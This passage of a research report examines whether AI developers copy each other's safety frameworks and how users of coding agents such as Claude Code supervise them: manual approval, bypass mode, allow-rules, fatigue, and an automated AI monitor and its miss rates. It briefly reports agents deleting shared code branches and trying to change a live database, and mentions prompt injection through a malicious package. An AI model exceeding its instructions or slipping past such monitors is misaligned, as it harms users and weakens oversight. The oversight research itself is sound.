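The simplest alternative explanation to copying is that developers adopt a practice because the law requires it. Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear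 what counts as a violation.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 can have compelled the first frameworks. The Act came into force only in August 2024, and its code of practice and SB 53 date from 2025. Anticipation of these laws is also a weak explanation, because the rules were not yet settled in 2023. Law explains the 2026 updates much better. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its voluntary policy. The compliance framework has to meet outside requirements, which leaves Anthropic freer to revise the voluntary policy.

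The law might encourage vagueness. If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, "we may notify the authorities" is safer to write than "we will". xAI and Google DeepMind both softened their wording in August and September 2025, when California was close to enacting SB 53. The timing only suggests a link, because both companies also had commercial reasons for the change. A legal duty to publish a framework could therefore increase the number of frameworks but lower their quality.

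Mistral, a leading developer in the EU, has published no framework and came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. This does not necessarily show that law is ineffective, because the European code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have one that it has not published.

A shared shock is an event or discovery that affects several developers at once. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in 2025, and it notes in its February announcement that some other companies have adopted similar ones. Those companies may have copied Anthropic, or, because leading models gain abilities at roughly similar times, they may have found the same danger in their own tests and chosen the obvious defence. The pause statements of 2026 may also reflect a shared shock rather than copying, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's came within days of each other,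 too quickly for either company to have seen how the other's statement turned out.

Staff and customers can also spread a practice from one company to another. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and talent.

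If Amodei is right, this is the closest example in the record to copying a success, because the rival learns that the practice won Anthropic a valuable recruit. The rival is also learning from its own loss, since it has just lost that recruit. But Amodei is a chief executive recalling events at his own company, and he names neither the practices nor the companies that adopted them. Records of why candidates declined job offers would be much stronger evidence, and large developers may well have them.

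### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Publication dates alone will rarely identify the cause, because most explanations predict that several companies will act within a short time. Their predictions differ on what happens just before a company acts and on which companies act.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Copying success | Companies adopt a practice after a rival has visibly gained from it | Internal discussions of the rival's results |
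| Matching a rival's conduct | Companies adopt or drop a practice soon after a rival does, whatever the rival earned | Draft policies and the dates when work on them began |
| Foresight | Companies act before any rival has gained or lost | Forecasts of how rivals will react |
| Law | Companies that a law covers act near its deadline, and others don't | Policies of developers just above and just below SB 53's size limit |
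| Shared shock | Each company acts when its own models reach a new capability | Dated results of internal tests |
| Staff or customers | Companies act after losing recruits or contracts | Reasons given for declined offers and lost sales |

The comparison under SB 53 looks cleanest, but too few developers may be near the size limit to compare. A developer below the limit may also comply because it expects to grow. Internal drafts would reveal more, but companies have little reason to release them unless a court or regulator asks.

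Individual provisions offer more data than whole frameworks. Stelling and colleagues published scores and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, and they intend to keep their method fixed. If they score new versions of the frameworks the same way, researchers could check whether a company tends to add a provision after a close competitor does, and whether it also follows companies it doesn't compete with. Close competitors share laws, staff and technical problems, so researchers would have to compare provisions that the law requires with those it doesn't. The scores would still cover only what companies write, and audits would have to establish whether companies follow it.

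If OpenAI reduces its safeguards under its competitor provision, it has promised to announce the change and share evidence that it remains more protective than the rival. Researchers could then see what OpenAI knew about the rival, how quickly it reacted, and whether a third company followed.

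## What users of AI agents do about checking

Few companies write frontier safety frameworks, but many people use AI agents, and each user decides how closely to check what the agent does. The best records of this come from programming. It accounts for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

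### Approving every action

The basic safety practice for users of coding agents is to approve each action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users who find the prompts tiresome can write allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance, or start a session in bypass mode, which removes nearly all the prompts.

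Checking takes a little effort at every permission prompt, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a session can have hundreds of them. It helps only when the agent tries something harmful, which most prompts don't involve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports, for example, that one agent inside the company deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change a live database.

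### Abandonment, or another way of supervising?

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents. As The Decoder reports, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

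Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is arithmetically possible. Suppose all users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. Increasing the share of sessions without approval from 20% to 40% would then raise the average interruption rate from 5% to 9%, even if nobody changed how they supervised either kind of session. A gap that wide is plausible, because someone who approves every step has little left to interrupt. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show whether the gap exists.

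The reasons for interrupting make the strategy look less like a replacement for approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents and found a similar pattern. More than half (57%) watched the agent and intervened when needed. But 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

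Wu and colleagues tested 110 combinations of an activity and a safeguard and found no link between giving agents more freedom and using more of the other safeguards. Such a link would be expected if users were replacing one safeguard with another. Programmers who allowed more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny when the agent asked for permission.

Some users limit the damage an agent can do in ways other than approving its actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. About half of the survey respondents set limits before the agent starts, and 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Turning off approval prompts inside a sealed-off virtual machine is reasonable, so a count of sessions without approval overstates how many users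 have given up on safety.

Watching an agent and interrupting it can keep it on task, but this protects against a harmful command much less than careful approval does, because a deletion can finish before the user has understood it. However, users may not have been approving commands carefully in the first place.

### How much approval catches

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they do object when asked to judge the work.

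Other figures in the announcement are harder to reconcile with careful review. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Almost all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything.

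In a direct test by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

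Human review would have added little to the automated check. Humans refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want this result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but people probably guard their own code better than a stranger's. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how programmers behave at work. The fall during a session is more informative, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

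Low attention also affects whether manual approval is worth the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, each interruption takes five seconds, and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. Over 50 working days, the user spends about 14 hours on prompts and meets one dangerous command. If the user catches every such command, checking saves time overall when the average one would do more than 14 hours' worth of damage. If the user catches only 13.6% of them, the damage would have to exceed about 100 hours. Once attention has slipped, Δ for manual approval can easily be negative, and a user who turns off the prompts loses little.

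Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose their mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Manual sessions may therefore involve riskier work, which could produce the gap even if both kinds of review were equally good.

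### Experience and fatigue

A user might stop checking because the agent has never caused trouble, because the prompts are tiring, or because colleagues have stopped and seem to get more done. Only the last is imitation. Comparing users by how long they have used an agent can't separate these causes, because someone with 750 sessions has had more trouble-free sessions, answered more prompts and had more time to watch colleagues than a beginner. People who keep using an agent that long may also have trusted it more from the start.

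Fatigue is the best-supported explanation for why users check less. In Anthropic's test, refusals fell within a single session, too quickly for testers to have learned from colleagues. In a small user study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. That count doesn't show how risky automatic approval is, since nobody knows how many sessions used it without an accident.

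Experience also affects how much users check. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 32% paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes an agent that adjusts its own autonomy, notes that programmers often find their preferred level of oversight only after working with an agent for a while. Experience and fatigue are hard to distinguish, even in interviews. One practitioner who had worried about permissions stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly, and either could explain the change.

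Bad experiences don't reliably make users return to checking. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-generated code, 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, but only 25% thoroughly read every line before running it. Careful readers reported fewer such bugs, so reading seems to help. Perhaps most respondents still don't read every line because most of these bugs were easy to fix.

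Hearing about other people's accidents may do even less. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of programmers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who knew of none, 43% did. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show which came first, and careless users may run into more incidents. Still, the results don't support the idea that publicising accidents would be enough to make users careful.

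### Do programmers copy their colleagues?

The best evidence of influence among colleagues comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) tracked which of the company's engineers tried Copilot CLI, a coding agent, between January and April 2026, and compared engineers whose colleagues had recently used it with those whose colleagues had not.

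| Colleagues who had used the agent | Increase in the odds of trying it |
|---|---|
| More than a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | 216% |
| The engineer's own manager | 82% |
| At least a quarter of those who regularly exchange code reviews with the engineer | 54% |

The links with continued use were weaker, at 66% for the first group and 22% for the manager. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that they can't separate influence from similarity, since engineers who work near each other may adopt a tool for the same reasons. The order of the figures also fits rather poorly with the idea that engineers copy success. Engineers presumably see an agent's results best in the code they review, yet the people whose code they review had the weakest link. Managers may have told their staff to try the tool, and people in a larger unit may share training and types of work.

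The study is also about trying an agent, and someone who copies a colleague's tool may not copy the colleague's checking habits. There is little evidence on checking itself. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, but the correlation was only 0.21. This pressure could come from comparing one's output with a colleague's, as in the copying models, or from a manager's deadline.

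Colleagues can read each other's code, but they seldom see which commands somebody approved. Only 20% of the respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. Pressure from colleagues should therefore do more to keep programmers reviewing code than to keep them reading approval prompts. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) quotes a programmer who won't stake a reputation on an AI answer without checking it elsewhere, and another who trusts colleagues less if they use AI heavily. Reading approval prompts doesn't affect a programmer's reputation in this way. Among programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67% among the others.

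Programmers do copy skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a task. Some skills approve certain tools in advance. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) traced 2.19 million adoptions of skills on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most copying happened in bulk, with projects taking whole catalogues from a few sources. A programmer who wants a catalogue for its useful skills can therefore adopt someone else's tool permissions without comparing the results of strict and loose checking.

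Skills that Seddik flagged as risky reached fewer projects than expected by chance (28.6% against 41.1%), so the copying isn't completely indiscriminate. But only 20.9% of copies incorporated a later edit of their source, so a permission that the original author has since removed may survive in most of the copies.

If Anthropic released its earlier figures on allow-rules, they could be used to test whether the rules spread by imitation. With adoption near 50%, growth of 5 percentage points every five weeks fits a model of copying with a constant payoff advantage. It also fits a model without copying, in which about 2% of the remaining users get fed up and write a rule each week. The two models predict very different growth at lower levels of adoption.

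| Share of users with a rule | Growth per five weeks, copying | Growth per five weeks, no copying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 points | 8.9 points |
| 25% | 3.8 points | 7.4 points |
| 49.5% | 5 points | 5 points |

Slow early growth would be inconclusive, because irritation may take months to build up and new users keep arriving. Fast early growth would be strong evidence against copying as the main cause. Records from company accounts would be better evidence, because they could show whether, among users who have answered the same number of prompts, a user's first session in bypass mode tends to follow a teammate's.

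### Outside programming

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some approved every action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

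People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and they then approved much of what the agent asked for. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under their rules, participants had explicitly approved 133.

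Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, slightly more than automated review did. That is far from the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Yan's participants also answered only 18 prompts, so they had little time to grow tired. Manual approval may work well enough for someone who sees only a few prompts a day, as might be the case with an agent that books travel or sorts email.

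None of these participants could see what anyone else did. Studies of social influence outside professional programming mostly examine whether people use AI rather than whether they check it. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) cites evidence that peer norms predict students' intention to adopt AI tools. Its own comparison of students in teams and alone is more relevant to checking, because it counts careful verification as part of deliberate use. Its title indicates that students were less deliberate in teams. They might have copied careless teammates, or each might have assumed that somebody else would check.

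An experiment could separate influence from similarity by controlling what people see. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), participants read different versions of a story about an office worker who sees that either colleagues or a superior usually ask for advice from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. The same design would work for checking, with colleagues who read every prompt in one version and click through them without reading in another. To test whether people imitate success, the experimenter would also have to vary how well those colleagues were doing.

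### When the supplier changes the default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became Claude Code's default permission setting for many users at once (Hall 2026, in *PSA*). In auto mode, the automated check reviews risky actions in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The new default applied first to Anthropic's individual and team plans, and users who had pinned another setting kept it. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. By early December, the latest version of Claude Code started terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan.

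Users did not need to copy one another for this to happen. If we counted only the people who personally approve each action, safety would appear to collapse, although the chance of stopping a dangerous command may have risen. Suppose a quarter of sessions ran in bypass mode, with no checks, and the rest relied on people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. Users would then have refused about 10% of dangerous commands. If all the sessions with human approval moved to auto mode, the share refused would be about 67%, and if the bypass sessions moved as well, it would be 89%. Users in bypass mode are therefore an important group, and Anthropic tried to reach some of them with a one-time prompt to switch.

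These figures come from the company's own test, and earlier results were less favorable. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The default therefore helps inattentive users most and could harm the careful minority if they accept it without thinking.

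In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. One of his examples is an innocent-looking software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. Such a weakness would expose everyone who relies on the same check, whereas inattentive humans make different mistakes at different times.

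Anthropic could compare thousands of sessions, so it could judge what checking achieves better than any single user could. It also had commercial reasons for the change. Agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer, and Anthropic reports that business customers in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Its announcement names companies that already use the mode and describes how they benefit, which invites other companies to copy them.

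Copying among the companies that sell agents may now matter more than copying among users. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its own automated review mode, and each company can see what the other offers and how customers respond. Users can still switch modes, but those who keep the default will see few approval prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn against inferring what users want from repeated approvals, which may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Keeping a default is even weaker evidence because it requires no decision.
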